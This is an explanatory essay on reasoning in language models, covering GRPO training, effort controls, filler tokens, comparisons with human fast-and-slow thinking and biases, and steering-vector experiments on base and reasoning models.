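DeepSeek's training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each solution with the model's other attempts at the same problem. Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are, is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each attempt's advantage is the difference between its reward and the mean, divided by the standard deviation.

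| Attempts | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 2 correct | 1 | (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73 |
| 6 wrong | 0 | (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58 |

The advantages add up to zero. Every token in a correct attempt gets the same +1.73, and the update makes each of those tokens somewhat more likely in its context. Every token in a wrong attempt gets −0.58 and becomes somewhat less likely. A correct attempt counts three times as much as a wrong one because correct attempts were rarer. If seven of the eight had been correct, the single failure would have had the largest advantage in magnitude, about −2.65.

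GRPO also limits how much one batch can change the model. For each token, it divides the new probability by the probability at the time of sampling, and it stops rewarding increases once this ratio passes a ceiling. A common ceiling is 1.2, so if a token in a correct attempt had probability 0.30, GRPO does not reward increases beyond 0.36. A separate penalty discourages large departures from a reference copy of the model.

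If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from that problem. With GRPO, the model therefore learns only from problems it solves some of the time, which is one reason researchers disagree about whether the method adds abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable.

### Where checking and backtracking come from

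Nobody at DeepSeek told R1-Zero to check its work. The rule that scores whole attempts is enough to encourage it. Imagine two chains that make the same slip and write 47 × 6 = 272. One carries on to 1,682, and all its tokens become less likely. The other writes "wait", redoes the product, gets 282 and finishes at 1,692. All of its tokens become more likely, including the "wait". (So does the original slip, because GRPO can't tell which tokens deserved the credit. Over many samples, slips turn up more often in failed attempts than in successful ones, and the training discourages them on balance.)

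During R1-Zero's training, the average response grew from a few hundred tokens to around ten thousand. DeepSeek published one chain of reasoning in which the model stopped partway through an algebra problem, wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here", and started again from the original equation. DeepSeek presented this as behaviour that emerged by itself.

Reinforcement learning can only reward what a model already writes occasionally, so it may be misleading to say that self-correction "emerged" from training. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Zichen Liu and colleagues (2025) found passages of self-correction in DeepSeek-V3-Base before any reinforcement learning. Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train two small models, Qwen and Llama, on a number puzzle. Qwen's accuracy rose to about 60%, but Llama's rose to only about 30%.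 Before training, Qwen had often checked its work and backtracked, while Llama had rarely done so. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama on examples of checking and backtracking before reinforcement learning, it caught up with Qwen, even when the examples ended in wrong answers.

Some of the extra length comes from how GRPO scores answers. In its original form, it divides each attempt's advantage by the attempt's length, so a long wrong answer is penalized less per token than a short one. A wrong answer of 1,000 tokens gets −0.58 / 1,000 per token, and one of 4,000 tokens gets a quarter of that. Liu and colleagues found that this rule pushes wrong answers in particular to grow longer. When they removed the division, their models reached similar accuracy and wrote shorter wrong answers. So a rise in length during training doesn't by itself mean that a model is doing more useful work.

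### Setting the effort

Early reasoning models wrote a long chain for nearly everything, including 2 + 2. Developers have since added several kinds of control.

Some models can switch between answering directly and thinking first. Anthropic released one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, and Alibaba followed with Qwen3 in April. Alibaba fine-tuned Qwen3 on examples of both kinds of response, with a tag in the prompt to show which was wanted. When thinking is off, the software places an empty thinking section before the answer, so the model continues as if it had finished thinking. Both modes use the same weights. Experiments that alter a model's internal activity provide evidence about whether the modes also share the same internal mechanisms.

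A token budget limits how long a model can reason. When Qwen3 reaches its budget, the software inserts a sentence saying that time is short and closes the thinking section, and the model answers from the reasoning it has produced so far. Alibaba reported that the model could handle these interruptions without being trained for them. To make a model reason for longer, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, replaced the marker that ends the thinking section with "Wait", which forced the model to continue. Their 32-billion-parameter model's score on the AIME rose from 50% to 57%.

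Training can teach a model to hit a requested length. Pranjal Aggarwal and Sean Welleck (2025), in *L1*, put the target in the prompt and used the reward

reward = (1 if correct, otherwise 0) − α × |target length − actual length|

With a penalty α of 0.0003 per token, a correct answer that runs 1,000 tokens over its target earns a reward of 0.7 instead of 1. The model therefore has to find the reasoning chain most likely to produce a correct answer at the target length.

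With adaptive thinking, the model chooses for each request whether to think and for how long. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, works this way, and users set only a general level of effort. Named effort levels, which change how long a model is likely to write, are now common. For example, when Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a new algorithm for a classic network problem in November 2026, they credited its main ideas to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on "a mixture of Ultra and Max effort", as Aaronson quotes them.

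### How much can a model do without writing anything?

Immediate answers have improved as well. In December 2025 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gave models competition maths problems and made them answer at once, with no chain of thought. He estimated how long a problem would take a person at the point where a model's success rate fell to half. For Claude Opus 4.5 this was about 3.5 minutes, and across successive models it had doubled roughly every nine months. The human times are rough, because Greenblatt had Opus 4.5 estimate how long a typical competitor would take. Even so, the best models at the time could immediately answer problems that take a person several lines of written work, so a model that writes a chain of thought may not have needed it.

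Greenblatt also tried adding tokens with no content. Opus 4.5's score rose from 45% to 51% when a string of counting numbers was placed between the problem and the answer. Repeating the problem several times helped about as much. Older models had gained nothing from such filler. In a 2023 study of Anthropic's models, Tamera Lanham and colleagues replaced the chain of thought with dots, and its benefit disappeared.

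The results for smaller open models are mixed. Jang and colleagues found that smaller models tended to gain most from filler tokens, but the position of the filler mattered a good deal. It helped before the word "Answer:" and hurt after it, because after a hundred spaces, a model tends to predict another. On one set of math problems, a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model did best with 256 filler tokens, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model also improved markedly with that number. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model gained almost nothing on that set or on a second one. The largest model they tested had 32 billion parameters, so their finding that bigger models benefit less may not hold for a system like Opus 4.5, which was also tested on harder problems.

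The theory explains why filler can help and why it can't replace a chain. Filler gives the network more columns to work in parallel but no more layers, so the computation remains within TC⁰. Jacob Pfau and colleagues (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, trained a small transformer to decide whether any three items in a list added up to zero. That problem splits into many independent checks, and with dots the model solved lists that it couldn't solve without them. It learned to use the dots only after training on examples that showed how to divide the work. In the five-cups problem, each swap starts from the result of the last, so more columns shouldn't help on long lists of swaps, and the model has to write down where the cups are.

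## Do language models err the way people do when they think fast and slow?

Some older language models made the same mistakes people make when they answer hastily, and made them more often than people do. Later models mostly avoid those mistakes, even when they have to answer at once. On questions of judgement, their biases are often the opposite of people's, and longer reasoning hasn't reliably reduced them. Models resemble people more closely in effort, because problems that take people longer also tend to take reasoning models more tokens.

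### Intuitive errors that came and went

Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023), in *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, gave trick questions to 455 people and ten OpenAI models, from GPT-1 to ChatGPT-4. They used 200 new questions, since the models had probably seen the famous ones in training. Of these, 150 followed the pattern of the bat-and-ball, widget and lily-pad problems. The other 50 were semantic illusions, which hide a false assumption. For example, people tend to say "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although Noah built the Ark.

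The researchers sorted the answers into correct ones, intuitive errors (the wrong answer the question was designed to tempt people into) and all other errors. On the 150 mathematical questions, the results were:

| | Correct | Intuitive error | Other error |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% | 7% |
| GPT-3-davinci-003 | 5% | 80% | 15% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 26% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 4% |

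The smallest models mostly failed in other ways. GPT-1, for example, answered one question with "a lot". Intuitive errors made up less than 5% of the earliest models' answers, 21% for a mid-sized GPT-3 and 70% to 90% for the largest versions of GPT-3. Apparently a model has to understand a question fairly well before it can make the intuitive error. Errors on semantic illusions rose and fell in the same way.

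ChatGPT usually wrote out some steps before answering, which seemed to explain its improvement. When the researchers told the older davinci-003 to use algebra, its intuitive errors fell from 80% to 29%, but its correct answers rose only from 5% to 28% because it made many more errors of other kinds. When they told the ChatGPT models to give the shortest possible answer with no explanation, ChatGPT-3.5 did about as well as before. ChatGPT-4's accuracy fell only from 95% to 88%, and its intuitive errors rose from 0% to 10%.

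The lack of a written chain of reasoning can't by itself explain the hasty errors. Neither davinci-003 nor the restricted ChatGPT-4 wrote a chain, yet davinci-003 got 5% right and ChatGPT-4 got 88%. This is a problem for equating an immediate answer with System 1 and a written chain with System 2, as *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) still does, using the bat-and-ball problem as its example.

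Hagendorff and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT had developed good intuitions from similar problems in its training data. They produced a similar effect in davinci-003 by putting solved examples in the prompt. Two examples raised its accuracy on widget problems from 2% to 92%, while bat-and-ball problems took 30 examples to reach 78%. This fits Evans and Stanovich's point that practice can make Type 1 responses accurate, but it also makes the System 1 label hard to test. Hagendorff and colleagues argue from the network's design that any answer given without a chain of thought must come from a System-1-like process. By that argument, an immediate answer counts as System 1 whether it is wrong or, because of training, right, so the label doesn't help predict which it will be.

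The ChatGPT models may also have learned a formula. Subtracting the known difference from the total and halving the result always solves bat-and-ball problems, and a model trained on enough examples can do this without detecting any trap. Puzzles altered so that the formula gives the wrong answer are a harder test. A memorised formula is a less likely explanation for the results on semantic illusions, which vary much more than bat-and-ball problems. ChatGPT-4 got 88% of the illusions right, compared with 18% for davinci-003.

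### Asking for two answers

People also sometimes get trick questions right immediately. Psychologists study this with the two-response design, in which each person answers a problem first on instinct and then again after thinking.

Raoelison and De Neys (2019), in *Do we de-bias ourselves?*, gave 62 people 50 versions of the bat-and-ball problem. In one, a building's residents have 340 dogs and cats, with 300 more dogs than cats, and the question is how many cats there are. The tempting answer is 40, but the right one is 20. People first had to answer within five seconds, about the time it takes to read the problem, while remembering a pattern of four crosses in a grid. They then saw the problem again and answered with no time limit and nothing to remember. The researchers coded each pair of answers with two digits, using 1 for right and 0 for wrong.

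| Code | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | wrong | wrong |
| 01 | wrong | right |
| 11 | right | right |
| 10 | right | wrong |

Of the 62 people, 38 scored mostly 00 (both answers wrong) from start to finish, even after 50 problems. Another ten began with 00 and then suddenly understood, always before the twentieth problem. Most of these ten scored 01 (only the second answer correct) just once and then 11 (both correct) almost every time. The remaining 14 gave a correct second answer from the first problem, and five of them gave a correct first answer too. On the usual account, in which System 2 corrects System 1, people who solve the problem should mostly score 01, but deliberation typically helped them only once or twice before they no longer needed it.

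*Single-Heuristic Reasoning* reports that, across this line of research, most people who are right after rethinking were already right the first time. This supports De Neys's objection to tying correct answers to deliberation. In *Computational models of dual system reasoning*, Purcell, Beucler and colleagues (2025) fitted six mathematical models of decision-making to data from two-response experiments. The simplest model, which treats the fast and slow answers as products of the same process with the same settings, fit about 70% of individuals best. These results are preliminary, but a language model that gets a trick question right immediately is doing something that people also do.

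The equivalent test for a language model runs the same network on the same problem with thinking off and then on. This is in one way a cleaner experiment, because researchers can check that a model wrote no chain of thought, whereas they can't be sure that a person with five seconds isn't deliberating. But a model samples its answers, so each mode needs many runs to estimate the probability of a correct answer, which might be 0.2 with thinking off and 0.9 with it on. The experiment also needs control problems in which the tempting answer is correct, to show whether a model's errors come from the temptation or from a general inability to solve such problems. Raoelison and De Neys's participants got 97% of their control problems right on the first try.

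The comparison is still imperfect because a person giving a second answer remembers the first, while a model with thinking on starts from scratch. A model that scores 01 (wrong first, right second) has therefore not necessarily corrected itself. Other experiments are needed to show whether it commits to an answer early in its chain of thought.

Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) come close to this design in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, which tests nine models on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe or want. One of its benchmarks, HiToM, uses stories with deceptive characters and asks questions up to the fourth order, about what one character thinks another thinks a third thinks, and so on. Qwen3-32B answered 58 of the fourth-order questions correctly both with and without thinking, 49 only with thinking, and 39 only without it. More than half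 of its correct answers with thinking were therefore also correct without it. But of the 97 questions it got right without thinking, it got 39 wrong with thinking. A slow system that corrects a fast one shouldn't turn right answers into wrong ones so often, though some of the 39 may have been lucky guesses, since the questions were multiple choice.

Across all nine models, reasoning gave no consistent advantage. Reasoning models beat their non-reasoning counterparts in every pairing on one benchmark, lost in every pairing on another, and had mixed results on HiToM. Gong and colleagues conclude that long deliberation harms social reasoning. OpenAI's o3 scored 84% on HiToM at its lowest reasoning effort setting and 69% at its highest. DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers clustered at 8,000 to 10,000 characters.

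The researchers capped each model's output at 2,048 tokens (roughly 8,000 characters of English) where they could, so many of the long wrong answers may simply be chains that hit the cap before reaching an answer. This would also explain why Qwen3-8B's score rose from 48% to 71% when the researchers stopped its thinking at 1,500 tokens and made it answer.

### Does more reasoning mean less bias?

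If reasoning works on a model as deliberation is supposed to work on people, a model should become less biased the more it reasons. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested this prediction on seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba, using 12,350 calls. The materials were 30 short management scenarios, five for each of six well-known biases. Each scenario had a neutral version and a version with a feature meant to trigger the bias, such as an irrelevant number. The models answered on a scale of 7 or 11 options, ten times per version. The bias score was

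s = k × (average answer with the trigger − average answer without it) / (number of options − 1)

where k is +1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score always means a shift in the direction people shift. Suppose, with invented figures, that an irrelevant high number moves a model's average answer from 5.0 to 6.6 on an 11-point scale. Then s is 1.6 / 10 = +0.16. The size of s, ignoring its sign, measures how much the trigger affects the model at all.

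Reasoning models were no less biased than their non-reasoning counterparts. Their average bias was slightly larger in all four families, but the overall difference of +0.031 could easily be chance (p = .157, 95% interval −0.010 to +0.074). The lower end of that interval is a reduction of only 0.010, and typical scores were around 0.25, so a substantial average reduction on these scenarios is unlikely.

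The number of tokens used made no reliable difference to any model's bias either. Kraishan set limits of 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 thinking tokens and recorded how many each model used. GPT-5.1 used about 117 whatever the limit. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often ignored the lowest limit and averaged 1,300 to 1,600. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 used more as the limit rose, from 437 tokens to 620, and its bias stayed flat.

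Only one of the six biases resembled the human one.

| Bias | What people tend to do | Average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | move towards a number they have just seen | +0.163 | +0.111 to +0.215 |
| Framing | choose differently when the same outcomes are worded as gains or losses | −0.336 | −0.403 to −0.245 |
| Loss aversion | weigh losses more heavily than equal gains | −0.586 | −0.914 to +0.031 |
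| Confirmation | favour evidence for what they already believe | −0.139 | −0.249 to −0.043 |
| Escalation of commitment | keep investing in a failing choice | −0.070 | −0.119 to −0.031 |
| Availability | judge by examples that come easily to mind | −0.035 | −0.068 to +0.005 |

All seven models showed a positive effect for anchoring and negative effects for framing, loss aversion, confirmation and escalation. With just five scenarios per bias, however, only the anchoring and framing results are statistically reliable after correction for multiple tests. Asking the models to restate every number before answering reduced anchoring in all five scenarios, but by only 0.015 on average, and this reduction could also be due to chance (p = .057).

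These results count against the behavioural analogy because the biases are mostly not the human ones and reasoning doesn't reduce them. The second result may not hold for much longer reasoning, which the study didn't test. Its chains were often a few hundred tokens long, and no average exceeded about 3,400. The loss-aversion scores are also hard to interpret. Kraishan suggests that the models may be choosing the option with the highest average payoff, regardless of risk. If so, their large negative score isn't an error, and better reasoning shouldn't remove it.

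Reasoning had a clearer effect in a shopping experiment. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) tested 3,600 agents, which are programs that operate a web browser, in a simulated online grocery. The agents ran on six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, half with reasoning off and half with it set to high. Each agent chose between two products in six categories. Some shops preselected one product, and others labeled one as having the highest customer satisfaction. The researchers varied which product they promoted, so agents unaffected by these nudges would choose the promoted one half the time.

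| | Reasoning off | High reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No nudge | 50% | about 49% |
| Product already selected | 92% | 86% |
| Customer satisfaction label | 96% | 98% |

Halimeh and colleagues had predicted both changes from dual-process theory. They class a preselected option as a Type 1 nudge, which works when people don't think, and a social cue as a Type 2 nudge, which works only if people consider it. A successful prediction is better evidence for the analogy than a resemblance noticed afterwards. But the effects varied widely between models. With reasoning on, Gemini 3.5 Flash kept the preselected product 48% of the time instead of 84%, while the weaker resistance to social cues came mainly from smaller models such as GPT-5.4-mini. A simpler explanation for both changes is that reasoning makes an agent weigh the evidence more carefully. Customer satisfaction is relevant information about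 a product and preselection isn't, so a more careful agent should follow the first more and the second less.

*AI agents are sensitive to nudges* likewise reports that more reasoning made the strongest models less sensitive to nudges but raised the cost of running them. When one option was preselected, GPT-5 cost nearly 30 times as much to run at low effort as at minimal effort.

### Belief against logic

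Psychologists call the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable "belief bias", as in the earlier syllogism about cigarettes. In *BIS Reasoning 1.0*, Nguyen, Tachibana and colleagues (2025) wrote 5,000 Japanese syllogisms that are logically valid but have unbelievable conclusions, and asked models whether each conclusion followed. GPT-5-nano got 69% right at its lowest reasoning effort and 99% at medium effort, much as dual-process theory would predict. But Qwen3-32B scored over 99% whether thinking was on or off.

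Both results are less clear than they look. The prompt didn't forbid explanations, so Qwen3 may have written out some reasoning in its answer even with thinking off. Every syllogism was valid, so the right answer was always yes. A model that always answered yes would score 100%, and one with a general tendency to answer no would seem to have a strong belief bias. Experiments on people avoid this by also including invalid arguments and believable conclusions. On a second set of more than 300 problems in which logic and belief conflict, thinking raised Qwen3-32B's score from 94% to 98%.

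An earlier study, *A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (2023), compared Google's PaLM 2 models with mReasoner, a program that simulates human reasoning and has a setting for how much it deliberates. Larger PaLM 2 models gave answers more like those of a simulation that deliberates a lot. This remained true when the researchers removed all the correct answers, so the larger models' mistakes were also more like those of a careful person. In the GPT-3 family, by contrast, larger models had made more of the mistakes people make when they answer hastily.

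### Training a model to be fast or slow

Ziabari, Ghazizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning on a Spectrum*, tried to train models directly in the two styles. They collected 2,000 questions, such as whether someone expects to ace an interview, each with an intuitive answer and a deliberate one. GPT-4o wrote most of the answers, and an expert revised about a fifth of them. They then trained copies of two small models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, to prefer one kind of answer over the other. They made both kinds of answer about the same length, 82 and 84 tokens on average, so that the models wouldn't just learn to write more or less.

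With one of the two training methods, Llama's results included:

| Test | Original | Trained fast | Trained slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| AddSub (arithmetic) | 82.5% | 80.8% | 89.9% |
| SingleEq (arithmetic) | 90.7% | 77.2% | 94.4% |
| CommonsenseQA (common sense) | 71.4% | 72.8% | 71.4% |
| StrategyQA (common sense) | 67.6% | 68.2% | 60.9% |

Ziabari and colleagues conclude that slow thinking suits arithmetic and fast thinking suits common sense. The claim about arithmetic is well supported. The evidence on common sense is weaker, because the gains over the original models were about one point or less, and the slow model's large drop on StrategyQA almost disappeared with the other training method. When the researchers mixed fast and slow training answers in seven proportions, accuracy changed smoothly between the two extremes. That looks more like Evans and Stanovich's modes, which vary by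 degree, than like two types of thinking.

The training also taught tone, because the fast answers were confident and the slow ones cautious. The slow models then used more hedging words, such as "might". A model can evidently learn to sound intuitive or deliberate without changing how much it computes per token, and its accuracy changes with the style.

### Do the same problems take longer?

People and models can be compared by effort as well as by errors. In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, Andrea Gregor de Varda and colleagues (2025) gave the same problems to people and to reasoning models, and measured people's response times and the number of tokens in the models' chains of thought. They counted tokens because a model's running time depends mostly on its hardware, according to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*.

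*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports how DeepSeek-R1's token counts correlated with response times on seven kinds of problem, from arithmetic to puzzles with coloured grids. Within each kind, the correlation averaged 0.57, which means that token counts account for about a third of the variation in response times (0.57² ≈ 0.32). Between kinds, it was 0.97, but this is less impressive than it sounds because it compares only seven averages.

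Part of the match may come from question length, since people take longer to read a long question and a model may write more about it. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), which tested inference to the best explanation, question length alone had a correlation of 0.67 with response time. After the researchers statistically removed the effect of length, a clear correlation remained for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B.

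Ivan Vankov and colleagues also objected that models may just tend to write a lot. They found that GPT-OSS-120B wrote lengthy chains even for 2 + 2, and that raising its reasoning effort barely changed its accuracy on five of six tasks. Hu and Wang tested this objection by comparing easier and harder sums, for example with and without carrying. The two GPT-OSS models wrote more tokens for the harder sums in 47 of 48 comparisons. Carrying reliably slowed people down when the sum was in digits but not when it was in words, and the larger model's token counts showed the same difference. A general tendency to write a lot wouldn't produce that pattern.

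The match also seems to depend on how a model was trained. Hu and Wang cite an experiment in which models learned to reason by imitating reasoning chains from models trained with reinforcement learning. The imitators still wrote long chains, but the lengths of these chains had an average correlation of only 0.34 with human response times, compared with 0.64 for the models they copied.

None of this requires people and models to solve problems in the same way, since any solver that works in steps will probably need more steps for a sum with carrying. De Varda and colleagues accept this limit, and replied to their critics that people and models are similar in how their effort varies with the demands of a problem, not in the procedure they use to solve it.

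## Does a language model contain two systems, or one that runs for longer?

A model with a thinking mode uses the same weights whether it answers at once or writes a chain of thought first, so in that sense it is one system that runs for longer. But one set of weights could hold two mechanisms, with the second active only during reasoning. Experiments that alter models' internal activity suggest that reasoning mostly reuses parts the base model already had, although some kinds of training seem to add something new. Psychologists have also become less sure that people have two systems.

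### Psychologists' doubts

Stanovich dropped the labels System 1 and System 2 because fast thinking isn't one system. Evans doubted that slow thinking is one either, and compared it to "ad hoc committees" that form for one problem and then disband.

In 2018 the psychologists Melnikoff and Bargh criticized the usual list of features, on which fast thinking is efficient, unintentional, uncontrollable and unconscious, and slow thinking is the opposite on all four. Kaj Sotala recounts their argument in *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning*. Four such features can combine in 16 ways, and only two of them fit the list. Melnikoff and Bargh pointed out that nobody had tested whether the features occur together like this, and that other combinations are easy to find. A skilled typist doesn't monitor each keystroke, but starts typing only on purpose. In the bat-and-ball problem,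 the thought of 10 cents is uncontrollable, since no experiment has made people think of 13 cents first. It is also intentional, because it comes only to someone who is trying to answer the question.

This is a bigger problem for the popular account than for Evans and Stanovich, who had already shortened the list of defining features. Magda Osman's objection is more fundamental. In Roitman's summary, she claims that a single system whose representations vary by degree fits the evidence as well as two separate systems do.

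De Neys doubts that intuition and deliberation play the roles the theory gives them. *When fast is right and slow is wrong (rethinking intuition and deliberation)* (Beucler and De Neys, 2026) describes an experiment with the question about Moses and the Ark. People who wrongly answered "two" were less confident than people who answered ordinary questions correctly, even when they had to answer quickly while holding something else in memory. They apparently sensed intuitively that something was wrong. Deliberation often fails to help. Telling people to stop and think improves their answers only slightly, and in a large meta-analysis the most biased reasoners corrected few of their errors however long they thought.

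### Comparing people and models feature by feature

So a language model could differ from the popular picture of two systems and still resemble people. It helps to compare the features separately.

| Feature | In people | In a language model | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory | holds a few items for a few seconds | the text written so far holds intermediate results | good |
| Automatic running | fast processes start by themselves, and people shift to slow thinking as a task demands | every forward pass runs to the end, with thinking on or off | partial |
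| Effort and cost | feels like strain and interferes with other tasks | takes more tokens, time and money | partial |
| Override of a first answer | a person doubts the first answer and revises it | a model drops an approach partway through a chain, but may never have produced a first answer | partial |
| Awareness | slow thinking is usually conscious and feels chosen | the chain is readable, but may misdescribe the computation | none shown |

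The match on working memory is the best supported. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) found that removing all tokens except those holding intermediate values didn't lower performance, and that changing one of those values changed the final answer. In the earlier example of 47 × 36, replacing 1,410 with 1,510 in the chain should lead the model to add 282 and write 1,792. Unlike the contents of human working memory, the text doesn't fade after a few seconds, although the model may give it little weight in later passes.

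Automaticity is harder to apply to language models because it doesn't separate the two modes. If a process is Type 1 when it starts without attention and runs to completion, then every forward pass is Type 1, including those that write a chain of thought. Halimeh and colleagues add that language models don't switch between modes on their own as people do. This is still true of models whose users turn thinking on and off, but less true of models with adaptive thinking.

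In a counting task, the effort models spent resembled System 2 only in part. *Counting on Thinking* (2026) showed models one letter per turn of a conversation and asked which of two target letters had appeared more often. With thinking off, the last letters influenced the answer most and the middle ones least. With thinking on, all the letters had a more even influence. Models also used more reasoning tokens when there were more letters to count, but close totals increased token use much less.

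Attention at the final question concentrated on the two ends of the sequence both with and without thinking, even though thinking made the answers draw on the middle as well. One would expect this if the written count changed the answers while the network read the sequence in much the same way. Nothing in such experiments corresponds to the feeling of strain. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) also warns against treating token counts as a measure of mental effort, because a chain of thought can be a rationalisation of an answer the model had already reached.

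Overriding an automatic response requires some process that notices a problem with it. In people, according to *Clarifying System 1 & 2 through the Common Model of Cognition* (2023), System 2 monitors automatic responses and steps in when they seem inadequate or risky. Reasoning models do something that looks similar in text. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) compared five reasoning models with five ordinary ones on 100 tasks. The reasoning models wrote about twice as many sentences (27.6 on average against 14.4), and a larger share of those sentences expressed uncertainty or abandoned an approach. But the models were abandoning steps they had just written, which may or may not match the answers they would have given immediately.

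### Slow thinking as a chain of fast steps

Sotala keeps the distinction between fast and slow thinking without adding a second system. On his account, slow thinking consists mostly of fast steps, with working memory carrying the result of each step to the next. In Kahneman's example of 17 × 24, a person might first notice that 10 × 24 is 240, which takes no more effort than 2 + 2. The slow part is keeping 240 in mind, remembering the original problem and choosing what to do next. Similarly, when someone counts the letter "a" on a page, recognising each one is automatic, and working memory holds the running total.

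This description fits a language model with a chain of thought fairly well, since every token comes from the same kind of forward pass. In Sotala's essay, the memory and the rules for choosing the next step still belong only to slow thinking. In a language model the text serves as the memory, so the remaining question is whether training gives a reasoning model new rules for choosing steps, new kinds of step, or both.

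Sloman argued for two systems in 1996 on the grounds that people can hold two contradictory beliefs at once, which a chain of fast steps doesn't obviously explain. In the bat-and-ball problem, someone may know from the algebra that the ball costs 5 cents and still feel that it costs 10. Sloman thought that only separate systems could produce both beliefs.

*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, a 2026 proposal by researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere, models a person as a single network that completes patterns. The same weights produce both short, intuitive completions and long, deliberate ones, an idea the paper takes from 2007 work by Cunningham and Zelazo. In this model, a person feels conflict when the network gives substantial probability to answers that can't both be right.

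Entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, measures this kind of uncertainty. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the network gives 10 cents a probability of 0.7, 5 cents 0.25 and everything else 0.05. The entropy is about 1.08 bits. If the probabilities were 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, it would be about 0.16 bits. In this theory, deliberation is a learned habit of generating more steps when entropy is high. The theory also explains why a memory task interferes with slow thinking. Rehearsing digits keeps interrupting the chain of steps, while a short completion finishes before the interruption matters.

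The proposal undercuts Sloman's argument, because one network can produce the conflict that was supposed to require two systems. It is weaker evidence about how people think, because the difference between fast and slow thinking is built into it and a two-system theory could fit most of the same experiments.

### Steering a base model

Researchers can test more directly how much of a reasoning model was already present in its base model. They use steering vectors, which are lists of numbers that they add to a network's internal activity while it generates text. A suitable vector makes a particular behaviour, such as checking a result, more likely.

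Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, took nine pairs of models, each consisting of a base model and a reasoning model derived from it. They first sorted the sentences in each reasoning model's chains into between 5 and 15 kinds of step, using patterns in the model's internal activity. They then trained one steering vector per kind for the base model and combined the pair into a hybrid, which works as follows:

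1. Both models predict the next token. If they agree, the hybrid writes that token.
2. If they disagree, a classifier looks at the reasoning model's internal activity and identifies the kind of step.
3. The program adds the matching vector to the base model's activity, a little over a third of the way up its layers, and the base model writes the token.

The reasoning model thus supplies the timing and the base model does the writing. Venhoff and colleagues measured how far the hybrid closed the gap in accuracy between the two:

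gap recovered = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning − base)

Three of the pairs show how much the result depends on training. MATH500 contains competition problems, which are harder than GSM8K's school maths.

| Base model and training of its partner | Test | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning model | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, reinforcement learning | GSM8K | 69.5% | 95.5% | 97.2% | 94% |
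| | MATH500 | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, imitation | GSM8K | 69.4% | 78.4% | 97.6% | 32% |
| | MATH500 | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | GSM8K | 45.6% | 44.0% | 94.3% | −3% |
| | MATH500 | 32.3% | 33.1% | 94.0% | 1% |

Four of the reasoning models were trained only with reinforcement learning. Over these two tests and a third set of competition problems, their hybrids recovered 76% of the gap on average. The program steered only about 5% to 12% of tokens. When the researchers chose the kind of step at random, which they tried in two pairs, recovery fell to between 20% and 28%. Steering with random vectors made the base model perform worse than it did with no steering.

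Four others had learned by imitating chains of thought from DeepSeek-R1, and the ninth, QwQ-32B, had learned by imitation and then reinforcement learning. Those five hybrids recovered only about 11% on average. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use steps it could already take, while imitation teaches it new steps. They concede that their vectors may instead capture the effects of imitation less well.

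The paper's title somewhat overstates the result. The hybrid consults the reasoning model at every token, and the researchers trained the vectors to make the base model reproduce that model's choices. For the two larger models trained by reinforcement learning, the hybrids recovered only 49% to 60% of the gap on competition problems, so timing leaves about half of the improvement on harder problems unexplained. All the tests were in mathematics, and the four base models in the reinforcement learning comparisons all belong to the Qwen2.5 family. A family that checks its work less often before reinforcement learning, such as Llama, might give a lower figure.

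### A signal that only the reasoning model acts on

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) had earlier studied the Llama pair in the table, the one in which steering recovered almost nothing. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, they looked for the source of its backtracking, where a reasoning chain changes course with a word such as "wait". They ran the same chains through the base model and the reasoning model. For each model, they averaged the internal activity about 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking and subtracted the average activity elsewhere in the chains. The difference is a direction they could add back as a steering vector.

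The two directions were similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.74, where 1 means identical. Adding the base model's direction to the reasoning model made it write "wait" and "hmm" more often, but adding either direction to the base model had no such effect. So the base model already contained the signal, and training gave it a new use in producing text that looks like backtracking.

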